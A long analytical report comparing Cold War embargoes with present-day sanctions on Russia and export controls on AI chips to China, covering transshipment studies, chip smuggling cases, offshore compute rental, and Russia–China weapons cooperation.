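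These shares alone don't show that the embargo created the partnership, because total trade also grew over the same years, from $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. China's trade with the bloc rose from roughly $0.3 billion to $2.25 billion, while its trade with everyone else fell only from $0.9 billion to $0.75 billion. Most of the bloc trade was therefore new rather than diverted from Western suppliers. But Western trade might also have grown if governments had allowed it. If suppliers outside the bloc had kept their original share of the larger total, their trade with China in 1953 would have been about $1.5 billion higher. The loss through exclusion therefore lies somewhere between $0.15 billion and $1.5 billion.

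The lower part of the range is more plausible, because China had little to pay with and Moscow offered credit. The CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations* attributes China's limited imports from non-communist countries partly to Western controls and partly to its inability to export much more. China and the Soviet Union had also signed their alliance in February 1950, four months before the Korean War began. The war brought both the embargo and a need for Soviet weapons, which makes cause hard to establish, as the war in Ukraine also does.

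Western goods reached China despite the differential, because the Soviet bloc could pass on products that CoCom allowed it to buy. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Differential International Trade Controls on Communist China* (1955) found that more than 100,000 tons of controlled Western goods reached China this way in 1954, through European bloc ports. They included over a quarter of China's iron and steel imports. But the controls also barred Western ships from carrying listed goods to China, even goods made in the bloc, so much of this freight had to travel overland at higher cost.

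| Who paid for the differential in 1955 | Extra transport | Premium prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $29–35m | $8m | $37–43m |
| Soviet Union | $48–67m | None estimated | $48–67m |
| Eastern European allies | $5–9m | None estimated | $5–9m |
| All | $82–111m | $8m | $90–119m |

By this estimate, a policy aimed at China cost the Soviet Union more than it cost China. That fitted a second American argument, that pressure would make China an expensive ally. In *U.S. Policy Towards Communist China* (1953), the National Security Council said that restrictions could oblige the Soviet Union to keep carrying "the burden" of assisting China, and it made damaging Sino-Soviet relations an explicit aim. But the Council doubted that pressure alone could break the alliance. It expected the main dangers to come from inside the alliance, including Soviet control in border regions, Mao Zedong's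 standing among communists, and quarrels over the amount of Soviet aid and how China would repay it.

Shipping costs were too small to break the Sino-Soviet alliance. China's share of them came to little more than 1% of its 1953 trade, and the CIA thought the costs would decline and would not significantly slow Chinese industrialisation. Aid was a more serious problem. Zhang argues in *Economic Cold War* that the embargo drove Beijing to ask for much more economic help than Moscow thought feasible, and that these disagreements contributed to the end of the alliance.

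The details Gray takes from Zhang's book support the first part of this. Stalin urged China to lower its planned growth rate from 20% to 15% because he worried about the burden on the Soviet Union. Moscow delayed military deliveries, refused to help with an aluminium plant in Guizhou and a steelworks in Wuhan, and expected China to pay for some goods in US dollars. The Soviet Union still supported 166 industrial enterprises between 1953 and 1957. In October 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai told colleagues China would keep seeking Soviet aid but should give up the illusion of relying on it.

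The timing is a problem for the rest of the argument. Britain asked in January 1956 to end the differential within a year. According to a CIA report on the negotiations, France proposed in May 1957 to abolish it over six to twelve months, and the United States offered to shorten the list. In June, a British minister told Parliament that his government had ended it (Hansard, 1957). From then on, the main allies treated China no worse than the Soviet Union, although the American embargo lasted until 1971. The worst rupture came three years later, in July 1960, when Moscow withdrew all its advisers and technicians from China. If dependence had been the main cause of the quarrel, relations should have improved as China gained other suppliers.

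A defender of Zhang could reply that years of refusals had already damaged the alliance, or that new access to Western markets made a break feasible. But the second reply implies that exclusion had kept China in the alliance and that easing it let China leave, which is nearly the reverse of the American plan.

Many historians put more weight on ideology. Lüthi, in *The Sino-Soviet Split*, traces the estrangement to Mao's growing radicalism and to disputes over Marxist-Leninist doctrine. H-Diplo's *Roundtable IX 25* (2008) introduces his book as by far the most comprehensive and authoritative account of the split. *Mao, Khrushchev, and China's Split with the USSR* reports the historian Chen Jian's view that the split was avoidable and harmed both countries. Chen also stresses ideology, along with Mao's need to mobilise people behind radical policies at home and a deep Chinese sense of victimhood.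 Others emphasise conflicting strategic interests. According to *The Diplomat*'s *Was the Sino-Soviet Split Borne of Ideology or Geostrategic Consideration* (2017), both camps accept that ideological and strategic differences existed but disagree about which mattered more.

The economic and ideological accounts can overlap. Zhang believes that sanctions helped prompt the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign for rapid industrialisation, which became one of the subjects of dispute with Moscow. But the Leap began in 1958, after America's allies had relaxed their controls, and Mao had domestic reasons for it. The embargo probably deepened China's existing dependence on the Soviet Union and gave the two countries more to quarrel about, but it does not explain why they split.

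The shared embargo did not bring China and the Soviet Union back together either. Their soldiers fought on the border in 1969, and Gray cites Chinese estimates that the Soviet share of China's trade fell from 54.8% in 1952 to 1.03% in 1970. *The Eisenhower Administration and Changes in U.S. Embargo Policy Toward China 1953-1958* (Qing, 1986) describes how President Eisenhower saw a looser embargo as a way to wean China from Moscow. Domestic opposition held him back. President Nixon lifted the embargo in 1971, about a decade after the split, so the case is weak evidence that the selective accommodation Crawford recommends can divide a working partnership. Accommodation did help to keep the two countries apart. By 1985, 95% of American licence applications to CoCom concerned exports to China.

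### Three isolated arms makers

Israel, South Africa and Taiwan shared no alliance and no ideology as binding as communism, so their cooperation is a better test of isolation as a cause. Each lost important partners in the 1970s. Taiwan lost its United Nations seat to Beijing in 1971 and American recognition in 1979. France, once Israel's main arms supplier, turned away from it after the 1967 war, and most African governments broke off relations with Israel around the time of the 1973 war. South Africa, under white minority rule, faced a voluntary UN arms embargo from 1963 and a mandatory one from 1977. Israel and Taiwan still bought American weapons, though not everything they wanted, so only South Africa faced anything like the exclusion that Russia or Iran faces today.

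Israel supplied most of the weapon designs. An Israeli shipyard built South Africa's first missile boats, and a yard in Durban built later ones. The boats carried a version of Israel's Gabriel anti-ship missile, which was also the basis for Taiwan's first anti-ship missile. Israeli engineers also helped South Africa upgrade its ageing French Mirage fighters into the Cheetah. South Africa contributed money and uranium. South Africa's ties with Taiwan relied more on ordinary trade and investment than on weapons.

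The journalist Sasha Polakow-Suransky used declassified South African papers to reconstruct South Africa's ties with Israel in *The Unspoken Alliance* (2010). He describes a secret security agreement that the two countries' defence ministers, Shimon Peres and P. W. Botha, signed in 1975. His claim that Peres also offered South Africa nuclear weapons is disputed, and Peres denied it. Much of the Israeli record remains secret, so the size of the arms trade is uncertain.

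Isolation seems to have made Israel more willing to work with South Africa by reducing what it stood to lose. During the 1960s Israel had courted newly independent African states and criticised apartheid at the United Nations, and a close military relationship with Pretoria would have put those friendships at risk. That risk mattered much less once most African governments had broken with Israel. A supplier that has lost its Western business makes the same calculation when it starts selling to a sanctioned customer.

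Israel's incentives changed again when the United States intervened. In 1986 the US Congress passed sanctions on South Africa and required the president to report on countries that broke the arms embargo, with a view to ending American military aid to them. Israel received about $1.8 billion a year in such aid. In March 1987 its cabinet announced that it would sign no new defence contracts with South Africa. Existing contracts continued, and in 1989 American officials suspected that a South African rocket test had used Israeli missile technology.

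Despite almost two decades of military cooperation, the other links weakened as isolation eased and better partners became available. Israel established diplomatic relations with China in January 1992, which made arms sales to Taiwan diplomatically riskier. Later that year, the United States agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters and France agreed to sell it 60 Mirages. The UN arms embargo on South Africa ended in 1994 with majority rule, and in 1998 South Africa switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China.

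This case supports the view that excluded states deal with one another mainly for convenience. It also suggests that Washington can pull a supplier away from an excluded customer if the supplier depends heavily on American help, as Israel did. China depends on the United States for some chips and a large export market, but not for its defence.

### Leaks, longer lists and angry allies

CoCom's troubles affected how much the states it targeted needed one another. Lind and Mastanduno report that in the early 1980s about 1,000 agents of the KGB, the Soviet security service, were working to steal foreign technology, including about 100 at the Soviet embassy in Tokyo and some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union held. The Pentagon calculated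 that such efforts had helped cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

Companies in CoCom countries also helped, sometimes knowingly. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned down earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Governments also approved thousands of exceptions each year during the détente of the 1970s. Moscow could get better technology from its opponents than from its allies. Such leakage weakens an embargo, but it also gives an excluded state less reason to build a bloc.

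Lind and Mastanduno also find that lists of forbidden goods tend to grow. Military and civilian technology overlap, so officials who start by restricting weapons go on to restrict the industries behind them. In the late 1970s the Pentagon shifted its attention from products to the knowledge needed to make them, which covered much more of the economy. Presidents added controls to punish Soviet conduct, and members of Congress attacked any sale that seemed to help the Soviet army. In the 1980s American officials still restricted personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Each addition meant asking allies to give up trade they considered harmless.

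A dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline divided the states imposing the embargo more than the states under it. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment containing American technology for the pipeline, even from their own factories. European governments told their companies to ignore the order and honour their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, a close ally of President Reagan, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend".

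CoCom did not prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival, but it may have slowed Soviet military development. Lind and Mastanduno cite Philip Hanson, a leading historian of the embargo, who thought it was "probably" an important constraint. A former head of the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno accept that controls probably mattered but give more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to spread and improve the technology it obtained.

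They argue that China is in most respects a harder target than the Soviet Union was. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The Netherlands and Germany do not feel threatened by China as they did by the Soviet Union. The allies have no common body that applies new controls everywhere on the same day, so Chinese companies have had time to stockpile equipment after Washington announced a restriction and before its partners followed. Above all, Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet enterprises were. However, the United States and its close partners still dominate the most advanced tools and designs, which favours export controls as much as it did then.

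Lind and Mastanduno go further and suggest that controls may speed up Chinese innovation, but the evidence for this is thinner. One of their main examples is DeepSeek, which trained R1 on Nvidia chips that were then legal to buy, so it succeeded partly because exclusion was incomplete. Their case that allies will tire of expanding controls is stronger, because it rests on behaviour that recurred over four decades. They advise against a formal successor to CoCom because some states, such as South Korea, might refuse to join if they had to choose openly between Washington and Beijing. A coalition that enforced a halt through chip supplies would face the same risk.

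### How far three cases can go

These three cases cannot show how often exclusion leads to a bloc, because all of them were chosen from excluded states that cooperated. Iraq, Libya and Yugoslavia were all under UN sanctions during the 1990s, and they did not build a joint technology industry. Estimating the frequency would require a list of all excluded states, including those that went without the restricted goods, relied on smugglers or made peace with their opponents.

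The cases also don't isolate exclusion as a cause. The two communist partnerships began as political alliances, and the Korean War affected both the embargo on China and China's need for Soviet help. Israel and South Africa are the closest example of cooperation caused by isolation, but each also had something specific that the other wanted. They could also build missile boats with skills that several countries had. Very few countries can make AI chips, so cooperation among today's excluded states may start more slowly.

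Excluded states can get as far as joint production, as the Soviet bloc's mainframes and the South African missile boats show. But a common embargo is not enough to keep them together, since China and the Soviet Union became enemies while both were under one. Exclusion from trade also did not make agreement on dangerous technology impossible. The Soviet Union helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, while CoCom was denying it computers.

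## What trade data show about transshipment and new suppliers

Since 2022 Russian companies have bought Western goods through third countries, much as the Soviet Union did under CoCom. Historians waited decades for records of the Soviet trade, but most of Russia's trading partners now publish customs figures every month. Economists use these figures to estimate how much of its lost Western supply Russia has recovered through indirect routes and how much it has replaced with goods from elsewhere, mainly from China. A German pump that reaches Moscow through Kazakhstan is evidence that sanctions leak, but a Chinese replacement matters more for the formation of a bloc because it is evidence that Russia is coming to depend on China.

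Chinese companies also obtain restricted chips through other countries. Customs figures reveal little about this trade, so most of the evidence comes from smuggling investigations, one company's internal records and US efforts to close the route.

### How researchers detect transshipment

Customs officers classify goods with the Harmonised System, an international list of more than 5,000 six-digit codes. Men's cotton shirts, for example, have a different code from men's synthetic shirts. Sanctions apply to particular codes or parts of them, so researchers can separate trade in restricted goods from other trade. They often focus on the Common High Priority List, Western governments' list of the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* gives capacitors, transceivers, ball bearings and automated machine tools as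 examples, and the list also includes computer chips.

The product codes in trade data are too broad to isolate AI chips. A single code for processors covers everything from cheap appliance controllers to the most advanced designs, so a rise in Russian imports under that code could reflect more chips for washing machines, missiles or AI.

Researchers look for goods that go missing in transit by comparing mirror statistics, the separate records that the exporting and importing countries keep of the same trade. The importer normally reports a slightly higher value because its figure includes insurance and freight. If Germany reports exporting far more pumps to Kazakhstan than Kazakhstan reports importing from Germany, some of the pumps probably stayed in Russia, which lies on the overland route.

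The invented figures below show how this works for a single product after sanctions begin.

| Illustrative trade | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exports to Russia | 100 | 20 | −80 |
| Exports to the transit country, by the exporter's records | 5 | 35 | +30 |
| Arrivals in the transit country, by its own records | 5 | 20 | +15 |

Exporters lost 80 in direct sales and gained 30 in sales to the transit country, so at most 37.5% of the lost trade reached Russia this way. Half of the extra goods never arrived in the transit country. The true share is probably lower, because some of the goods that did arrive will have gone to local customers. A Kazakh shop that used to buy German tools from a wholesaler in Moscow may now order them from Germany. But traders may also have used other countries, so researchers need to add up all the plausible routes.

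General growth could also explain part of the rise. Economists account for this with triple differencing, which measures the gap in growth between restricted and unrestricted goods exported to the transit country, then subtracts the same gap for exports to the rest of the world. Suppose exports to the transit country rise by 80% for restricted goods and 50% for unrestricted goods, a gap of 30 percentage points. Exports of the same goods to the rest of the world rise by 15% and 10%, a gap of 5 points. The estimated effect of the sanctions is the difference between the two gaps, 25 points. This method removes the effect of anything that raised all trade with the transit country or all trade in the restricted goods, but wartime demand could still distort the estimate.

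### How much Western trade Russia recovered

The most detailed study is *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, by three economists connected with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024). It covers monthly exports from the European Union and the United Kingdom between January 2017 and December 2023. By the end of 2022, EU sanctions covered all or part of about 2,200 product codes. The study focuses on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, so traders can move goods across the union's internal borders with few checks.

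European exports to Russia more than halved after March 2022. European exports to the three neighbours rose sharply, and those of restricted goods rose by an extra 20–45% relative to other goods. The new routes appeared within two to four months. The three countries' own exports of restricted goods to Russia more than tripled relative to other goods. Trade in restricted and unrestricted goods had followed similar paths before the war, so an earlier trend is unlikely to explain the divergence.

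However, this trade replaced little of what Russia had lost. The extra exports to the three countries came to about 10% of the fall in direct European sales of restricted goods. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) puts the share below 10% but finds that rerouting replaced more than half of the lost trade in many products. If those products include parts that Russian arms factories cannot get elsewhere, rerouting could seriously undermine the sanctions despite the low average.

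About half of the extra European exports to the three countries never appeared in those countries' import records. A lorry bound for Kazakhstan could unload in Russia instead. The import and export records had closely matched before the war, but in 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points. The drop was larger for restricted goods than for unrestricted ones. The missing goods were worth more than $2 billion in each of 2022 and 2023.

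Traders can also mislabel what they sell. Javorcik (2023) gave the example of an industrial X-ray machine, which sanctions cover, shipped under the code for a dental one, which they do not. She had noticed that exports of goods similar to restricted ones were also rising. The fuller analysis a year later found no sign that mislabelling mattered much overall. Some of the rise may have been legitimate trade in goods that European companies no longer wanted to sell directly to Russia.

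European exports of restricted luxury goods, such as ski suits, to the three neighbours also rose faster than exports of unrestricted goods. Wartime demand does not easily explain this, because luxury goods are of little use in making weapons, so sanctions are the more likely reason for most of the rerouting.

Rerouting also responded to pressure. In February 2023 the EU banned the transit through Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. From March the gap between restricted and unrestricted goods began to narrow, somewhat faster for dual-use goods than for others. Chupilkin and colleagues think the growing threat of secondary sanctions contributed. They also found less rerouting of products whose buyers usually need bank financing, which suggests that cautious banks limited it.

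Other research points the same way but can sound more alarming. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* describes the export boom to Central Asia and the Caucasus as far too large to serve local demand and identifies Germany and Italy as its main drivers, though it describes the evidence as circumstantial. A flow that is huge for Kyrgyzstan may still be small beside Europe's former trade with Russia. The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, also concluded that diversion offset only part of the West's lost exports, according to bne IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom*.

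The routes stayed open after 2023. The Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a Washington organisation, reports that flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025. Odessa Journal calls the increase significant. But flows of other goods may have fallen, so the increase is weak evidence about the total.

None of these estimates applies directly to chips. Most of the world's chips are made in Asia and never pass through Europe, so European export records would not show whether they reached Russia.

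### New suppliers and China's share

Russia filled more of the gap by buying from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Chinese and Turkish exports to Russia dipped in March and April 2022, then rose well above their pre-war levels. Chupilkin and colleagues found that Chinese sales of dual-use goods grew significantly more than sales of goods not under sanctions, and that sales of heavy-duty trucks rose markedly. The Institute of International Finance found that China, Turkey and India all increased their exports to both Russia and Central Asia.

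Chinese exports of dual-use goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan grew 17–57 percentage points more than those of unrestricted goods to the same countries. Chupilkin and colleagues suggest that sellers of sensitive goods may have preferred to supply Russia indirectly rather than openly. A Chinese company would have little reason to do so unless it wanted to protect its business with the West.

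Turkey belongs to NATO, yet its sales followed the same pattern as China's. Sales by American allies followed a similar pattern in Early's study of older sanctions.

In 2023, China supplied more than 90% of Russia's imports of high-priority goods, the most sensitive category, according to data cited by C4ADS and reported by the US broadcaster VOA. This is strong evidence that Russia depends on Chinese sellers. Chinese sales did grow, but the share alone can't be used to tell how much, because it also rises when other countries sell less. If China had sold Russia 30 of every 100 units before the war and kept selling 30 while everyone else's sales fell from 70 to 3, its share would have reached 91%.

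The 90% figure also includes goods regardless of who designed them, so it mixes resold Western goods with sales of Chinese technology. An American chip that a Hong Kong trader ships to Moscow can count as a purchase from China, and so can a component from a foreign-owned factory in Shenzhen. Maggard told VOA that Russia's war production benefits from both Chinese equipment and Western equipment routed through China.

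VOA also mentions reports that China has held back some of its advanced chips and precision machinery from Russia where a sale could bring Western sanctions on the Chinese seller. If the reports are accurate, China, Russia's main supplier, is most restrictive with the technologies that an AI bloc would need.

Russia pays more for the goods it imports. Chupilkin and colleagues report a substantial increase in the unit values of goods exported to Russia, directly or indirectly. A unit value is the value of a shipment divided by its quantity. It rises when sellers charge a premium for risk, but also when buyers choose more expensive models, so it is only a rough measure of the premium. For AI chips, Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia products reach Russia at a premium but gives no figure.

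### Russia's market for AI chips

Russian sales figures, unlike customs codes, distinguish brands. According to data from the Russian analysts TAdviser, reported by Tom's Hardware, the Russian market for AI processors grew by roughly 20% in 2025 to 62.7 billion rubles. About 84% of the processors sold were Nvidia's. Chinese products therefore made up at most about 16% of units sold, and less if buyers also chose chips from AMD or Russian companies.

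Almost four years after the United States and its allies cut Russia off from advanced electronics, American-designed cards imported outside the manufacturer's sales channels (grey imports) still outsold Chinese substitutes there by at least five to one. The cards came through China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India. All of these countries except China have close ties with Washington.

The figure is a weaker measure of computing power, because it counts a gaming card the same as a server processor that costs many times more. The most popular model was the RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card that can run small AI models but is a poor choice for training large ones. If, hypothetically, 84 Nvidia gaming cards sold for $300 each and 16 Chinese server processors for $5,000 each, Nvidia would have 84% of the units but only about a quarter of the spending. The data show that Chinese chips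 have not displaced Nvidia's among ordinary Russian buyers, but they do not show what the largest Russian data centres use. Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, wants to run its main AI model on Chinese processors.

Chinese chipmakers did much better at home, where they sold nearly 41% of the AI server cards shipped in 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC seen by Reuters and published in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives the underlying figures.

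| Supplier | AI cards shipped in China, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 2.2 million (55%) |
| All Chinese suppliers | 1.65 million (41%) |
| of which Huawei | About 812,000 |
| of which T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 |
| of which Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 |
| of which Cambricon | 116,000 |

IDC counted cards for servers, while TAdviser's figures include gaming cards, so the comparison with Russia is loose. Even so, it is some evidence against the idea that exclusion by itself drives buyers to Chinese chips. Russia was under much stricter controls than China, where Nvidia could still sell some products legally, but Chinese suppliers appear to have had a smaller share in Russia. Beijing had pressed Chinese agencies and companies to buy domestic chips, and Chinese suppliers had more than enough customers at home. Russians buying a few cards at a time could also easily find a smuggler. A bank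 that needs thousands of matched processors and support from the manufacturer would have much more trouble getting these through smugglers, so Russian demand for Chinese chips may grow fastest among the largest buyers.

The two Russian figures, over 90% of high-priority imports from China and 84% of AI processors from Nvidia, are compatible because they cover different years and different goods, and a trader in China can sell Nvidia cards. Russia needs Chinese companies to deliver goods, but for AI it still relies mainly on American designs.

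### Smuggled chips and shell companies

China also has grey imports. The Cipher Brief, a US news site on national security, describes a smuggling ring that operated in 2024 as "Luxuriate Your Life". The ring reportedly bought $390 million of Dell and Supermicro servers containing banned Nvidia processors and moved them to Malaysia for delivery to Chinese customers. If a server with eight processors cost $300,000, the ring would have bought about 10,000 processors. That is enough to train a capable model, but only about 0.3% of the 4 million AI cards that suppliers shipped in China in 2025. Successful smugglers leave false paperwork or none, so known cases give only a minimum for the total.

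Huawei got round the controls on a larger scale by having chiplets made abroad. Chiplets are small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer combines in one package. According to testimony to the US Congress, Huawei used shell companies to deceive TSMC into making about 2 million of them for its Ascend 910 processors. If each processor used two, that would be enough for a million processors, more than all the AI cards Huawei shipped in China in 2025.

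Some of Huawei's Ascend processors contain chiplets made by TSMC in Taiwan, which makes it harder to tell the resale of Western goods from the sale of Chinese technology. A Russian company that bought one would seem to be buying a Chinese product, but TSMC would have made its most important part. China could not keep supplying these processors if TSMC checked its customers properly. Huawei's sales volume therefore overstates how independent its supply was, at least while the stock of chiplets lasted.

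Analysts disagree about how much smuggling weakens the controls. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that the controls remain effective because they raise the cost of Chinese AI development. He said Washington could reduce smuggling to negligible levels with chips that verify their own location. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US research group, considers perfect enforcement unrealistic and would settle for keeping evasion small, costly and risky. A permanent Chinese supply of competitive AI chips would be much harder to reverse than smuggling, and Sanders thinks controls on chipmaking tools are the most important way to delay it.

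### Rented computing in South-East Asia

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that arranges computing power in South-East Asia, provides some evidence of how heavily Chinese companies rent chips abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They totalled $13.3 billion and included large deals with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba.

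In one entry, Megaspeed recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, or about $3.4 million each. That price would fit Nvidia's largest standard Blackwell system, a cabinet of 72 processors. If the order was for that system, it covered about 44,000 processors, more than four times the estimate for the smuggling ring. Another entry recorded a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both orders amended an agreement to supply computing power, so customers could have used the processors without moving them to China.

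The $13.3 billion probably overstates the computing power that Chinese companies received. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the records include about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. The total also includes advance payments and loans, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Reuters could not establish how many of the deals Megaspeed carried out, who used the equipment or whether the parties had the necessary licences. The records do not show any hardware reaching China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

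Even a fraction of these deals would show that a leading Chinese company was willing to commit billions of dollars to American chips. The company looked for them in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore is a close security partner. This trade connects China to American technology through countries friendly to Washington, and does not connect it to Russia or Iran.

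### The rule of November 2026

The US licensing rule that took effect on 19 November responded to this kind of renting. It sets a limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 H100s. This measure combines the number of operations a chip can perform each second with the length of the numbers it handles. Blackwell processors are faster, so fewer of them would reach the limit, and Megaspeed's order for 615 systems would have exceeded it many times over.

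The rule contains several measures against obvious ways round it.

- Operators cannot divide a Chinese customer's work among small sites, because the limit applies to linked data centres as a whole, including sites that share workloads over a network.
- According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of companies from the restricted countries. If a data centre will not supply information about its customers, the supplier must assume a prohibited use.
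- An operator that already has the chips needs permission before it starts using them for such customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not an AI processor, Morrison Foerster notes. This could make it harder to repeat Huawei's use of shell companies.

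The Bureau of Industry and Security claims that its earlier controls already covered such renting, but this is hard to reconcile with its past statements. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older guidance that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Companies that rented to Chinese customers before November therefore had some reason to think they were acting legally, and their deals are poor evidence of deliberate evasion.

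Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau gave no estimate when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Without a baseline, it will be hard to tell whether the rule has reduced this renting or moved it to companies with better-hidden owners.

### Investigations and delays in Washington

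Enforcement has been slow. Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges. Singapore police are also investigating the company.

Unnamed officials blame Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for part of the delay. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Commerce Secretary Reportedly Blocked Crackdown on Suspected Nvidia Chip Smuggling*, President Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, August and November 2026, but Lutnick resisted it, partly because he feared worsening trade tensions with China. Axios first reported this, and NDTV's *Trump Official Lutnick Stalled Crackdown On Nvidia Chip Diversions To China*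 summarises its report. A source told CBS News that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). The Commerce Department disputes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick about this at a White House meeting, and says it followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case.

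The government then acted quickly. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced the remote-access rule and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. This admission was unusual and fits the reports of a split. Eight days later the government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex.

If the officials' account is right, the chance of punishment was low because the United States chose not to act on suspicions it already had. A coalition enforcing a halt through chip supplies could be just as reluctant to act, since its members would also have trade with China to protect.

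The intermediaries' governments have shown some willingness to cooperate with Washington. Besides the Singapore investigation, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Disclosure would help inspectors find large groups of chips, regardless of who rents them.

Tighter enforcement could also leave China with fewer chips to spare for Russia. If companies like Alibaba can no longer rent Nvidia's chips abroad, they will probably order more from Huawei. Reuters reported that Apex made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in South-East Asia. That is roughly a third of the revenue Huawei expects from AI chips in 2026, and more than four times what all Russian buyers spent on AI processors in 2025.

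## Records of joint projects between Russia and China

Customs figures cover only goods that cross a border, so they omit chip design licences, workshops that Russian companies open in China, and papers that engineers from both countries write together. These ties are better evidence of a technology bloc than resold Nvidia cards.

*A Marriage of Convenience* (Maggard, 2026), from C4ADS, is the most detailed account of joint projects between Russia and China. It presents 13 case studies of cooperation on advanced conventional weapons, meaning non-nuclear weapons with high precision, long range or great destructive power. Its sources included Russian trade records, company filings, leaked documents and academic papers, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones*. Because the report is about weapons, it covers chips and AI only where arms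 makers need them.

### Three time horizons

In the six near-term cases, Russian companies obtain parts, tools and know-how from China, or plan to move production there. Stankomashstroy, a machine-tool maker under US sanctions since 2023, wants to build five-axis machines, which can cut metal parts from many angles, at an industrial park in Shaanxi province. In a Ukrainian-language interview, VOA's *Звіт*, Maggard suggested that the company had tired of bringing parts into Russia through third countries and decided to build in China, where sanctions matter less. The company announced the plan in 2023, but Actualno's *Руският военнопромишлен комплекс става все повече китайски* reports that C4ADS could not confirm that production had begun. C4ADS found only that the owner had registered a company in China.

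Another five cases concern the medium term, in which state-owned arms makers share designs and test results. Rubin, a Russian submarine design bureau, made 12 shipments to China between 2015 and 2023, worth more than $80 million in total. The buyers had ties to military procurement or to state-owned shipyards. VOA reports that the shipments appear to have contained submarine concepts and testing documents. From 2022 to 2024, a Russian state institute tested scale models of aircraft in its wind tunnels at least nine times for Norinco, a large Chinese arms maker.

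The Russian rocket maker Splav sent Norinco documents for a "reconnaissance rocket" in 2014–2015 and apparently again in April 2022. This was probably a rocket that releases a drone in flight. In 2025 China unveiled a drone that launches from a Norinco rocket system. C4ADS thinks the Russian documents helped Norinco work faster, but bases this mainly on how similar the weapons look.

The two remaining cases follow individual scientists whose joint papers could lead to lasting research partnerships.

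Most of the medium-term cases are one-way transfers, in which Russia sells knowledge or testing services that China uses in its own weapons. In a 2026 paper, the US Army command T2COM also found limited evidence of overt joint development or licensed production of advanced weapons. The main exception it cites is the Garpiya-3 attack drone, on which Chinese experts worked with a Russian company, first in China and then in Russia.

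Maggard concludes that this kind of cooperation has persisted, and grown in some areas, even as Russian arms exports to China have fallen. His cases are good evidence that the cooperation exists but weaker evidence of how fast it is growing, because he selected them as examples of cooperation and did not compare them with projects that failed or never started.

The records are also mixed evidence on whether exclusion caused these projects. VOA notes that many of the links predate the 2022 invasion and that some grew after 2014. Rubin's earlier shipments and Splav's first documents date from years when Russian arms makers already faced Western sanctions, though much narrower ones than after 2022. Exclusion explains Stankomashstroy's plan to build in China better than it explains these earlier dealings, because the plan seems intended to avoid sanctions.

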